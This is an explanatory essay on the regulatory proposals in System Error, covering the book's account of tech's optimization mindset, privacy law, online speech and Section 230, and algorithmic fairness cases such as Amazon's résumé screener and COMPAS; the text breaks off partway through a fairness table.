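# Rob Reich's Proposals for Regulating Big Tech and AI in System Error

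## The book and its case for democratic regulation

*System Error: Where Big Tech Went Wrong and How We Can Reboot* is a book about how democracies should govern the technology industry. HarperCollins published it in September 2021. Its three authors teach at Stanford University, in the middle of the industry they criticize. Rob Reich is a philosopher who had earlier written about the power of big philanthropy, and who advised the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024 and 2025. (Robert Reich, the former US Labor Secretary, is no relation.) Mehran Sahami is a computer scientist who joined Google in its start-up days and helped invent email spam filtering. Jeremy Weinstein is a political scientist who served in the Obama administration. According to the book's website, Sahami is also a limited partner in several venture capital funds, so he has money in the financing system that the book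 faults.

The book grew out of an undergraduate course, Ethics, Policy, and Technological Change. In an interview for the College Board's *Patching the Technology of Democracy*, Weinstein traced the course to 2016, when the three began looking for a way to counter what they saw as tech utopianism on campus. They went on to teach it to about 300 students a year and added an evening version for people working in the tech industry.

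*System Error* argues that elected governments, not companies, should settle the conflicts of value that technology creates. The book calls these conflicts value trade-offs, choices in which more of one good means less of another. Its standard example is end-to-end encryption. A messaging app that uses it protects privacy so well that neither the company nor the police can read a message, even one between terrorists. At present, whoever designs the app decides how much security to give up for how much privacy. In an interview for The Browser's *System Error*, Reich said that the book was "not a policy blueprint" and offered it as a framework for thinking about the trade-offs.

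### Three causes

Weinstein told The Browser that the current situation resulted from how engineers think, how investors finance companies, and Washington's decision not to intervene.

Reich and his coauthors call the engineers' habit the optimization mindset, which treats every problem as one of maximizing something measurable. In their *Boston Review* review of the book, *Can Big Tech Serve Democracy*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the economist Glen Weyl (2021) describe the technique behind the habit. An engineer first picks a quantity to maximize or minimize. That choice yields an "objective function", which ranks all possible solutions from best to worst. The engineer then works out the available resources and the hard constraints, finds the highest-ranked solution that fits them, and revises the answer as new information comes in.

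Reich sees two ways for the first step to go wrong. If the goal is bad, pursuing it efficiently makes the world worse. If the goal is good, the engineer still has to replace it with something a computer can count. Facebook set out to connect people, Reich said in Stanford HAI's *Rebooting the System* (2021), but its main measure of success was the number of people on the platform, which is a poor measure of human connection. The habit of optimizing also spreads beyond work. *System Error* gives the example of Soylent, a meal-replacement powder whose inventor regarded food as an inconvenience. He designed it to supply nutrients for as little money and time as possible, without considering pleasure, company or culture. Reich told Stanford HAI that the biggest problem with this mindset is political, because people who expect government to optimize become skeptical or even cynical about democratic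 institutions.

Farrell and Weyl consider this analysis the book's greatest contribution and extend it. They argue that people in politics disagree not only about solutions but also about what the problem is, such as whether racism consists of individual preferences or of social forces. When citizens don't share a ranking of outcomes, an engineer has no objective function to write down.

An optimizer with a few thousand users does limited harm, but venture capital, the second cause, gives it billions. A venture fund depends on the rare start-up that grows enormous, and it needs such a success to keep its own investors. The fund therefore pushes companies to dominate their markets fast, Weinstein explained on Denizen's podcast *Aligning Big Tech with Rob Reich and Jeremy Weinstein*, and a design choice reaches everyone before anyone has studied its effects. Sridhar Ramaswamy, who once ran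 Google's advertising business, described the pressure to grow from inside the company at an event with Reich, transcribed in Unfinished's *The internet needs new systems that aren't only centered around efficiency*. He said that a company growing by less than 20% a year no longer counts as a growth company, so advertisements kept taking up more of Google's pages. In his view, none of the individual decisions was wrong, yet ten years of them left advertising dominant. He was talking about the pressure to grow in general and did not mention venture capital, so the pressure may well outlast a company's early backers.

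The third cause is the regulatory oasis, the authors' name for the decades in which Washington left the internet industry largely unregulated. Weinstein attributes it to a deliberate choice by President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore in the 1990s. A 1996 law known as Section 230 shielded platforms from most liability for what their users post, and the administration also cut back the government's role in overseeing data collection. When the podcast's host, Jenny Stefanotti, asked whether lobbying explained the lack of regulation, Weinstein said he thought it did not explain the early years. He said politicians had spent 10 or 15 years deregulating everything, including finance, and the companies captured Washington only after they had grown.

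Stefanotti asked why nobody in the 1990s acted on what economists already knew about externalities, the costs that a product imposes on people who neither make it nor buy it. Weinstein answered that the harms were not yet visible. That is plausible, but it fits poorly with his accusation in The Browser that politicians showed "deliberate indifference." It is easier to defend his more careful claim that Clinton and Gore chose not to intervene for reasons that made sense at the time, and that their successors still did not intervene after the harms had become plain.

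### DoNotPay

System Error uses the example of DoNotPay, a service that contests parking tickets for its users at the click of a button. Its founder, the Stanford graduate Joshua Browder, calls parking tickets a "tax on the most vulnerable". Reich and his colleagues reply, in their own summary of the book, that cities issue tickets for good reasons. Fines keep drivers away from fire hydrants, driveways and spaces for disabled people, can reduce traffic, and pay for public services. One successful appeal has little effect, but software that wins appeals across many cities and countries changes parking policy without the agreement of voters or councillors. Browder may be right about parking tickets, but Reich and his colleagues object that his opinion becomes everyone's policy because he can write software.

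*Reboot Required*, a review in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, found this an odd grievance. It argues that DoNotPay gives citizens power against an opaque and infuriating process, and that the authors blame the technologist without asking whether cities enforce their parking laws fairly. The criticism has some merit, because a wrongly issued ticket doesn't deter anyone from blocking a hydrant, and drivers have a legal right to contest it. The example supports the authors' case only when the software gets valid tickets cancelled, and they give no indication in their summary of how often that happens.

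The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, later took up a different complaint about the company. DoNotPay had advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC (2025), the company never tested whether its chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer, and it hired no attorneys to check the quality of its legal features. In letters to members of the public who had commented on the case, the agency also alleged that DoNotPay misled customers by claiming to detect a small business's legal violations from only an email address. On January 16, 2025, the commissioners voted 5–0 to approve a final order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations,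 according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

The order undermines the Free Beacon's picture of an app that empowers citizens, since subscribers were paying for legal help that nobody had checked. It also does little to support the book's argument, because the commissioners enforced an old rule against deceptive advertising and did not weigh Browder's view of parking tickets against a city's. Browder still decides the trade-off that troubles the authors.

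### Why the authors do not trust companies to regulate themselves

Self-regulation means that companies write and enforce their own rules without being legally required to. Reich describes the past thirty years as a series of apology tours in which something goes wrong, the chief executive says sorry, and the company promises that its clever people are working on it.

Reich would object even if the promises were sincere. He calls Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Facebook, the "unelected governor" of the speech of more than three billion people. Reich told Denizen that it might be fine for Zuckerberg to make the same decisions for 100,000 people if he had plenty of competitors. His concern is mainly Facebook's scale and the lack of alternatives, rather than Zuckerberg's character. Removing the profit motive doesn't solve the problem either. When Stefanotti held up Signal, an encrypted messaging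 app owned by a nonprofit, as a better model, Weinstein objected that its founders had decided for everyone else that privacy matters more than stopping terrorists and traffickers, just as a company might have done.

Knowledge inside a company does not solve the problem either. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal documents about the platform's harms. Sahami told the College Board that the company's researchers had brought their findings to executives, who then decided what to optimize. Executives can likewise ignore the advice of an ethics panel that their company appoints.

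Reich still sees some use in voluntary schemes. He praised the film industry's age ratings, which no law requires. He also called Facebook's Oversight Board, an outside body whose rulings on disputed posts bind the company, a worthwhile experiment. But when Stefanotti pointed out that Facebook had decided which powers to hand over and had a strong incentive to hand over few, Reich agreed. By that reasoning, voluntary schemes can supplement law but not replace it.

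*System Error* also calls for engineers to have a professional ethic like that of medicine or law, where someone who breaks the rules can lose the licence to practise. Computer science has no equivalent. At an event described in the Computer History Museum's *Rebooting Big Tech* (2021), Reich said that a compulsory ethics course would not be enough, because ethics belongs in the entire curriculum. He and his co-authors have worked on this with colleagues at Harvard and MIT in a project called Embedded EthiCS, which teaches ethical dilemmas alongside the technologies that raise them. Inside companies, Reich considers a chief ethics officer a mistake, since everyone else then treats ethics as someone else's job. In an interview with Nonprofit Quarterly, Sahami offered as a model the machine-learning start-up Hugging Face, whose chief executive has made ethics the job of every employee. Sahami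 also gave Amazon some credit for scrapping a biased hiring tool that its engineers could not fix.

Stefanotti doubted that professional ethics would hold up against the lure of stock options. Weinstein conceded that they would be weak alone and said that the book treats them as one of three remedies, alongside checks on corporate power and a more capable government. The comparison with medicine supports his point more than he indicated, because medical ethics depend on a sanction from the state. Doctors fear losing their licences because the law forbids them to practise without one, whereas nobody needs a licence to write software.

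### Democracy as referee

Reich's case for preferring government's judgment starts from a complaint he often hears in Silicon Valley, that democracy delivers poor results. He thinks people who make this complaint misunderstand what democracy is for. Citizens want different things, so government has no single objective to maximize. Democracy gives citizens a fair way to handle their disagreements because each has an equal voice, officials answer to voters, and the losing side can reopen the question later.

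*System Error* owes much of this argument to Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of the "open society". Political thinkers since Plato had asked who should rule, a question that invites the answer "the wisest". Popper asked how to organize institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. In passages that readers have collected in Goodreads' *System Error Quotes*, Reich and his coauthors adopt Popper's question and look for rules that let citizens remove bad leaders, rather than for the most expert leaders. They add a modest claim of their own, that people who cannot agree on a good society can usually agree on the worst outcomes to avoid, such as cruelty to disadvantaged groups or the creation of second-class citizens.

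*System Error* acknowledges democracy's faults, including politicians who do not understand technology, rival bills that never pass, and a strong bias toward leaving things as they are.

Agreement about the worst outcomes supports some rules better than others. It could justify forbidding a bank to use a lending model that excludes a racial minority, but it cannot settle how much encryption to permit, because some people most fear mass surveillance and others an undetected terrorist plot. On such questions, the authors have to rely on fair procedure and on voters' power to remove officials who chose badly. Weinstein seems to recognize the difference. At the Computer History Museum event, he suggested that government begin where consensus is closest, and he named data privacy, the use of algorithms in high-stakes decisions, and the effects of AI on workers.

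### Leaving the platform

Many of Silicon Valley's founders hold a libertarian view that democratic regulation is unnecessary. On this view, people who dislike Facebook can delete it, and if billions stay, they do so by choice. Reich traces the outlook to *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, a manifesto in which John Perry Barlow declared the digital world beyond the reach of nation states.

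All three authors answer with a comparison to roads. Nobody would accept a government that built highways and let people buy cars but provided no lanes, stop signs or speed limits, and told anyone who complained to drive carefully or stay at home. Traffic rules make driving safer for everyone, and each person still decides whether and where to drive.

The comparison to traffic rules works well for externalities. A careful driver can still die in a crash someone else causes, and a person who quits Facebook still lives among voters who get their news there. It works less well for speech, because people disagree bitterly about which posts do harm, whereas nearly all drivers want to arrive safely and so largely agree on what traffic rules are for.

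Stefanotti offered a more attractive version of the libertarian position, in which many companies build products on different values and people choose the ones they share. Weinstein replied that such variety will not appear without rules that let users take their data elsewhere, require rival services to work together, and stop dominant firms from buying challengers. Ramaswamy's experience supports his view. After leaving Google, he founded Neeva, a search engine without advertising, and found that browsers would offer it as a default option only once it had succeeded. The authors have the stronger argument here, because the freedom to leave a service is worth little without alternatives.

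### Rule by experts

Reich met the other rival to democracy at dinner. Around 2016 or 2017 he joined a group of well-known Silicon Valley figures, whom he does not name, to discuss a hypothetical new territory devoted to the maximal progress of science and technology. Someone proposed Google's hiring test as the citizenship test. Reich asked whether the place would be a democracy. Almost everyone at the table said absolutely not, because democracy holds back progress, and they preferred to put a benevolent technologist in charge. Reich sums up their attitude as a belief that democracy is broken, slow and inefficient. (He told the Unfinished audience that the story is not in the book. Farrell and Weyl write that it is.)

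He replies that knowing how to build a platform that connects people does not make Zuckerberg an authority on who should have which rights to speak. Even if it did, he argues, Americans would not let one person decide the question.

The Free Beacon's reviewer applies this argument to the book's own proposals, writing that regulators can optimize as blindly as engineers and that the book merely replaces Silicon Valley's experts with the government's. The reviewer's example is Lorena Gonzalez, a California legislator whom the authors admire for a law that reclassified gig workers. By the reviewer's account, Gonzalez invented statistics to support the bill, cheered when 200 people lost jobs she considered bad, and ignored an outcry from affected workers.

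Weinstein gave the authors' best answer when he told the College Board that the most important decisions about technology are decisions about competing values, and that "you don't need to be a technologist to weigh those value trade-offs". Experts can explain what a design does and what else is possible, but choosing is "a collective enterprise, not an expert or elite one". The rest of the answer comes from Popper, who argued that officials will make mistakes and that the test of a system is whether citizens can undo them.

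By that test, the Gonzalez case is less damaging than it looks, because voters were able to make a correction. In November 2020, Californians passed Proposition 22, which let companies such as Uber and Lyft keep treating their drivers as contractors. Facebook's users have no comparable vote. But the companies paid for the Proposition 22 campaign, so the episode also shows how money can influence the correction.

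The charge that this amounts to rule by experts is harder to dismiss. Legislatures settle the broad trade-off and leave the details to agencies, which do much of the actual weighing of values and whose staff voters can remove only indirectly. Weinstein wants those officials to have more scientific knowledge, which would make them less dependent on lobbyists but no easier to vote out. His reply shows that the authors do not intend rule by experts. Whether they avoid it depends on how much each law leaves to officials' discretion and on whether the losing side accepts the decision. Farrell and Weyl doubt that Americans are currently willing to accept it. They write that people fight over politics because they fear what the other side will do with power, and that a fair procedure does not remove this fear.

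## Rules for personal data and online speech

Personal data is the first area where Weinstein thinks Americans agree enough for government to act. In an interview for NPR's *New Book Answers The Questions* (2021), he called technology companies' data collection a "Wild West" and contrasted it with the US treatment of medical and school records, each of which Congress covered with its own privacy law decades ago. No comparable federal law covers search history, even though a person's searches may reveal the same illness as their medical file.

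### Why consent fails

Reich and his coauthors think users' consent to data collection means little, though companies usually cite it in their defence. They point out in Stanford News' *We all have the power to shape the future of technology* (2021) that terms of service are long and full of legal language, so people may not know what they are giving away. Sahami also objects that the controls for limiting collection are "buried five screens down" and wants apps to ask people plainly what privacy they care about.

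Even with clearer terms, users would have no bargaining power. Sahami told the College Board that companies can write more or less whatever terms they like, because the only alternative is not to use the app. Sometimes people aren't asked to agree to any terms. *Blown To Bits* (Abelson, Ledeen and colleagues, 2021) describes a Taylor Swift concert in 2018 where fans stopped at video kiosks to watch clips of the singer. A camera in the kiosk sent their pictures to a "command post" in Nashville without their knowledge.

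Sahami argues that sharing personal details with friends is a private choice, but that once billions of people do it on one platform, "a large fraction of the planet doesn't have privacy anymore." One person's consent can also expose other people. A user who uploads an address book hands over the phone numbers of people who never joined the service or agreed to anything, an externality that a better consent form doesn't remove.

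### Sweeney and the governor's hospital records

Organizations that share data often promise to remove names first. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed how little this can do to protect privacy. A Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees had given researchers the employees' hospital records without names, and Governor William Weld assured the public that the records were anonymous. They still contained each patient's ZIP code, date of birth and sex. Sweeney, then a graduate student, paid $20 for the voter roll of Cambridge, where Weld lived, which listed the same three facts beside each voter's name. Six voters had Weld's date of birth, three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his ZIP code, so Sweeney was able to identify his hospital record.

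In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that the same three facts uniquely identify 87% of Americans, or about 216 million of 248 million people. Philippe Golle repeated the analysis in 2006 with the 2000 census and got 63%. The health-data researcher Daniel Barth-Jones later noted that many Cambridge adults were not on the voter roll, so the match alone did not prove that no other man fit the description. These corrections make the method less certain, but a technique that works on most of the population is still a serious problem. A patient who agrees to the release of "anonymous" records cannot know what other lists they will later be combined with. Federal health rules now offer a partial fix that requires no action by the patient. An organization that wants to treat records as anonymous can remove most of the ZIP code and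 all of the birth date except the year.

### A federal privacy law

In a 2021 CNN article, *Facebook isn't the only problem*, Reich, Sahami and Weinstein asked Congress to require social media companies to disclose what data they collect, explain in accessible language how they use it, and seek consent. The law would also let users take their data to a competitor. Reich told Stanford HAI that the law should be comprehensive and named two early examples, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act.

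The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, forbids organizations from using personal data unless they have one of six legal grounds, such as consent or the need to fulfil a contract. People can see, correct and delete the data an organization holds on them, and national regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. California's act, in effect since 2020, by contrast generally lets a company collect data until a resident objects. Residents can see their data, have it deleted and forbid its sale. The state's attorney general and a specialized privacy agency enforce the act.

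Reich and his coauthors ask Congress for better consent, which fits poorly with their own argument that consent fails. Plain language would make terms easier to read, but it would not give users any bargaining power or protect the people in someone else's address book. Privacy lawyers have made a similar criticism of the European model. Solove, in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, argues that lawmakers expect individual rights to do far more than they can. According to a Jotwell review of his work, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone regards notice-and-consent rules, including the GDPR's, as a band-aid and would go further by letting people sue companies for privacy harms, often through class actions.

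Maryland's law fits the diagnosis more closely and protects people who never read the terms. Since October 2025, it has limited companies to collecting the data they reasonably need for the product a customer requested, and it has banned the sale of sensitive data even if the customer agrees.

Reich expected state privacy laws to force Congress to act. He told Denizen in 2021 that no company wants to comply with 50 different laws, so the industry would itself push for a federal one. By January 2026, nineteen states had comprehensive privacy laws in effect, or twenty counting Florida's narrower law, but Congress had not passed one. A House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, but the bill never reached the House floor. Its successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, collapsed in June 2024 when the committee's leaders cancelled the vote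 on it.

Lawmakers could not agree on whether a federal law should override stronger state laws, or on whether individuals should be able to sue. The patchwork of state laws led companies to want a single federal rule, as Reich predicted, but they wanted it to replace California's. Californians in Congress did not want to give up protection their state already had, and this became one of the main obstacles to a federal law. The newsletter Reboot had warned in its 2021 review that the book underestimated how fiercely companies resist regulation, citing Google's threat to shut down its search engine in Australia over a proposed law there.

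### What the GDPR achieved and what it cost

European regulators have used their power to fine companies. They imposed the largest penalty, €1.2 billion, on Meta, Facebook's parent company, in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

Evidence on everyday tracking is less encouraging. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites and the outside technology firms, such as advertising and analytics services, that received their visitors' data. A week after the GDPR took effect, the average site used 15% fewer of these firms. The market had also become about 17% more concentrated, because sites tended to drop small firms and keep large ones, especially Google. Both changes had disappeared across the market as a whole by the end of 2018.

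Rebecca Janssen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR led about a third of them to leave and that launches of new apps then fell by half. Some of the apps that left were surely no loss, and a few may have left because they depended on data they should not have had. But Janssen and her colleagues argue that nobody can predict which new apps will succeed, so fewer launches mean fewer successes later. The finding is awkward for Reich and his coauthors because they want both strong privacy rules and more competitors for the dominant firms. A start-up cannot spread legal costs over billions of users as a large company can. A US law could reduce the conflict by exempting small firms from paperwork but not from limits on the data they collect.

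### Encrypted messages

*System Error* does not always favor more privacy, and end-to-end encryption is one example. Reich told Stanford News that engineers alone decide how to balance privacy and public safety, although "the rest of us also have a stake in" that balance.

He offered Apple as a contrast. In August 2021 the company announced software that would compare photos being uploaded from iPhones to iCloud with a database of known images of child sexual abuse. To Reich, this showed that a company could build a competing value, children's safety, into its product. Security researchers objected that governments could press Apple to search for other kinds of images. Apple postponed the plan within weeks and dropped it in December 2022. Apple's managers made both decisions, so Reich's complaint about who decides still applies.

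His description of the trade-off is weaker. Encryption protects security as well as privacy, and spies and criminals can also exploit access built for the police. In 2024 US officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers had broken into American phone companies, including systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. That December the federal cybersecurity agency advised senior officials and other likely targets to use end-to-end encrypted messages. Citizens can weigh privacy against policing, as Weinstein wants them to, but they first need to know whether it is technically possible to build access that only the police can use.

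Moving the decision from a company to a government doesn't guarantee a public debate either. Early in 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud data. British law forbids a company to disclose such an order, so voters could not reconsider the decision until a leak to the *Washington Post* made it public. Apple then withdrew its strongest encryption option from British users.

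### Free expression, dignity and information

Weinstein told the College Board that three goods compete on social media: free expression, the individual dignity that toxic speech threatens, and the healthy information ecosystem that democracy needs. Platforms can reduce abuse and falsehood by removing more speech, but doing so restricts expression. Tweed (2021), in *Will the Facebook Papers be the Catalyst for the Big Tech Reboot?*, quotes the book's warning that a commitment to free speech which lets misinformation threaten democracy "is also threatening individual dignity."

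That sentence combines two harms, misinformation and abuse, that need different remedies. A false claim about a vaccine can mislead millions of people without insulting anyone, and large numbers of abusive messages can drive a journalist offline even if none of them are false.

The book proposes "reducing virality" and "dedicated anti-trolling laws to police mob-style attacks on journalists". Both proposals are known from the hostile review in the Washington Free Beacon, which quotes them only in fragments. The reviewer describes reducing virality as slowing the spread of posts that fail an internal fact-check. The review does not make clear whether platforms would do this voluntarily or under a legal order, and in the United States the proposal's constitutionality depends on which it is.

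In their CNN article, Reich and colleagues start with measures that would leave decisions about posts to the platforms. They want Congress to give independent researchers access to platforms' data so the researchers can measure how much the algorithms increase people's exposure to misinformation and hate speech. They also suggest mandatory audits of those algorithms and outside checks on whether platforms follow their own published rules.

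Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, explained on Denizen how access could work. The Federal Trade Commission would compel large platforms to admit vetted researchers to secure facilities that the companies control, and the researchers would publish their results after a privacy check. Persily expects companies to behave better once they know someone may be watching. Senators introduced a similar bill in 2021 and again in 2023, but it did not pass.

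Reich mentioned an even less direct measure, the economist Paul Romer's idea of a tax that rises with a company's digital advertising revenue. The tax would weaken companies' incentive to keep people scrolling without requiring officials to judge individual posts.

### The First Amendment

The Free Beacon's reviewer objects that free expression "is not the government's to police, outside of strict bounds". This is largely correct as a description of American law. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so Facebook may hide a false or hateful post, but Congress generally may not order it to. Speech does not lose the amendment's protection just because it is false or hateful. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about having won military medals.

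A platform may choose to reduce virality, but courts would probably strike down a law requiring it to slow doubtful posts. A law against trolling could punish threats, stalking and incitement, which the Constitution does not protect, but it would have trouble dealing with a mob of thousands of people who each post one lawful insult.

A limit that applies regardless of a post's content has a better chance in court. The political scientist Wendy Tam and colleagues propose restricting the volume of online speech, on the model of the "time, place and manner" rules that let a city restrict loudspeakers at night. WhatsApp voluntarily adopted a limit of this kind in April 2020, when it let users forward an already much-forwarded message to only one chat at a time. The company reported that the spread of such messages fell by 70%. The limit slowed true messages as well as false ones, and a similar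 law might survive a legal challenge because of that neutrality.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is the Supreme Court's main ruling on how far a state may control moderation. Florida and Texas had passed laws to stop large platforms from suppressing conservative opinions. Texas barred platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida restricted the removal of political candidates and news organizations. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion also said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and ranks posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. A state may not override those choices to create what it considers a better balance of opinion. The same reasoning would block a law that forced platforms to suppress misinformation.

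Kagan's opinion did not decide whether the First Amendment protects a feed whose algorithm responds only to users' behaviour and applies no standards of its own. A feed that only maximizes clicks, *System Error*'s main example of a bad objective, may therefore have less protection than one that a company moderates with care.

Even transparency rules can face First Amendment challenges. In September 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation, finding that it probably forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. Requiring companies to share data with researchers may be easier to defend, because they would not have to describe their opinions. Balkin (2023), a constitutional scholar at Yale, is among those who worry that companies use the First Amendment to escape regulation.

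### Section 230

Section 230 prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what someone else posts, and it separately protects good-faith decisions to remove material. Congress passed it after a New York court held in 1995 that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. That ruling made it safest for companies not to moderate at all. The Cato Institute's *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230*, a libertarian defence written 30 years after the law passed, argues that responsibility belongs with the person who posts, and credits the rule with the growth of countless websites.

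In *Sunset and Renew*, Stanger, Lanier and Tang propose letting Section 230 expire and replacing it with a law that protects human speech but not "algorithmic virality". The Future of Free Speech's *I Built This Algo Brick by Brick* (2025) replies that platforms need algorithms to handle the volume of posts, and that ranking posts is editorial judgment, which the First Amendment protects.

That reply can backfire, because a platform that calls its feed editorial now risks losing Section 230's protection for its recommendations. In August 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia considered the death of a ten-year-old girl who had attempted a "blackout challenge" after TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of it. The judges reasoned that if recommendations are a platform's own expression, as *Moody* suggests, then Section 230 does not cover them, because it protects only against liability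 for other people's speech. Courts elsewhere have read that protection more broadly.

Reich gave no firm answer on how to amend Section 230. He told Denizen that free speech and Section 230 were "significantly more complicated" than a tax on advertising, and the CNN article does not mention the law. Rose (2021), reviewing the book for the *Wall Street Journal* in *After the Disruption*, thinks Section 230 needs to be rethought from the ground up and finds most of the book's remedies "high-minded and general". That complaint seems fair on this subject. Repeal would do less against misinformation than many of its supporters hope. Someone who believes a lie about vaccines usually has no legal claim against the person who told it, so there would be no liability for the platform to share. Repeal would expose platforms mainly to claims such as defamation, and they might well delete lawful posts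 to be safe.

### Meta's retreat and Europe's alternative

For now, American law leaves most moderation to the companies. In 2021 Reich called their work with outside fact-checkers a worthwhile way to move decisions outside the companies. In January 2025 Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States. He said that the fact-checkers had been politically biased and that Meta's systems removed too many harmless posts. Volunteer users now write and rate corrections, known as Community Notes. Meta also relaxed its rules on posts about immigration and gender. Its Oversight Board later criticized the company for making the changes hastily.

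Meta's figures for early 2025 partly support each side. The company reported about half as many mistaken removals in the United States as in the previous quarter. Across Facebook, bullying and harassment rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of content views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent material rose to about 0.09%. These figures do not measure misinformation, so they cannot show whether the fact-checkers were worth keeping. The argument in *System Error* does not depend on the answer, because it is about power. One man reversed a policy that affected billions of people, and *Moody* protects his right to do so.

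The EU took a different course with its Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. These platforms must explain removals to users and hear appeals, assess the risks their services pose to society, submit to independent audits, and open data to approved researchers. These requirements are close to the list the authors gave Congress. The act does not itself ban false statements that are otherwise lawful. Critics argue that a company facing fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover will remove lawful posts to show that it has reduced a "risk", and their objection has some merit because the word is vague.

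The first fine under the act did not confirm that fear, since none of the violations concerned the opinions that the platform allows. In December 2025, two years after opening its case, the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for using a misleading "verified" badge, keeping an inadequate public record of its advertisements and obstructing researchers. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into sexualized images made with X's chatbot, Grok, and in February it preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll and autoplay were addictive by design. The US government nevertheless treats the European approach as censorship. Weeks after the fine, it barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the act, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the country.

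## Rules for algorithmic decisions and for automation at work

Algorithmic decisions come after personal data on Weinstein's list of subjects for government. In these decisions, a computer model makes or guides a choice about a person, such as whether to offer a loan, a job or bail. The most frequent example in System Error is a hiring tool that Amazon built and then abandoned.

### Amazon's résumé screener

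Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, describes the project using accounts from five people who knew it. From 2014, a team at Amazon built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models learned to recognize some 50,000 terms, and the tool gave candidates one to five stars. The models favored résumés with verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Goodman, in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, writes that a tool that looks for résumés like the old ones is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

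Amazon's engineers edited the models to treat those terms neutrally, but nobody could guarantee that the models would not pick up other words associated with men, as they had picked up the verbs. Sahami told Nonprofit Quarterly that people cannot find such a bias by inspecting the model, because it consists of millions of numbers whose combined effect no one can interpret. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

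In a passage collected by Goodreads, Reich and his coauthors call Amazon's model a failure but not the process of "analysis, attempted repair, and eventual abandonment". That is generous to Amazon, which also had a commercial reason to drop the tool. Dastin's sources said that it recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random. Amazon's commitment to fairness would have faced a harder test if the tool had found excellent engineers but still disfavored women. Recruiters had also looked at the tool's recommendations, though Amazon said they never used it to evaluate candidates. The public learned of this only because insiders talked to a reporter, more than a year after the project ended. The case is better evidence for outside inspection than for trusting a company's diligence, and Reich and his coauthors themselves refuse to rely on companies' goodwill.

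### Fair outcomes and fair procedures

*System Error* distinguishes two kinds of fairness. Substantive fairness concerns the outcome of a decision, such as how many qualified women get an interview. Procedural fairness concerns how the decision is made, such as whether the same rules apply to everyone. The authors want algorithms to meet both standards and propose three safeguards.

In an algorithmic audit, people independent of a model's owner test it for error and discrimination. Reich told Stanford HAI that audits are especially important where public institutions use algorithms. The authors also want transparency, partly because people tend to see a process they can't understand as unfair, which damages a public body's legitimacy. Sahami wants due process, so that a person can challenge a decision "in a meaningful way". An audit can't replace due process. It may show that a bail tool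 is accurate on average even though one defendant is in jail because a clerk attached someone else's conviction to the file.

The book discusses James Vacca, a New York City councilman who proposed a law in 2017 requiring city agencies to publish the source code of their algorithms and let members of the public submit their own data to see the results. According to ArtsJournal's *New York City’s Bold, Flawed Attempt to Make Algorithms Accountable* (2017), many of those involved wanted to go more slowly, and the council replaced the disclosure requirements with a task force.

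Under the law, the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) could only make recommendations, which agencies did not have to follow, and it could not require them to hand over proprietary information. Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) quotes Albert Fox Cahn, a privacy advocate who attended some of the task force's meetings, describing delays and then "outright denials" of information. A city spokesman replied that Cahn had attended three meetings out of several dozen and misrepresented the facts.

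New York has since moved part of the way toward Vacca's goal. Agencies now report their algorithmic tools every year, and a record number did so for 2025, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). In November 2025 the council unanimously passed bills to create an office that would assess the tools and set rules for buying them. City & State (2025) counted this as at least the third attempt in six years. None of these measures requires agencies to publish source code, but that may matter less than it seems. For the reason Sahami gave, a rejected Amazon applicant would have learned little from the code. They would have learned more by testing the system with their own data, which Vacca also proposed allowing.

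### Why no audit can satisfy every definition of fairness

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had labelled about 45% of black defendants as higher risk, but only 23% of white ones. The company that sold it answered, also correctly, that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

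Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 100 people. In each group, it flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correct warnings | 40 | 16 |
| False warnings | 10 | 4 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Share of these wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

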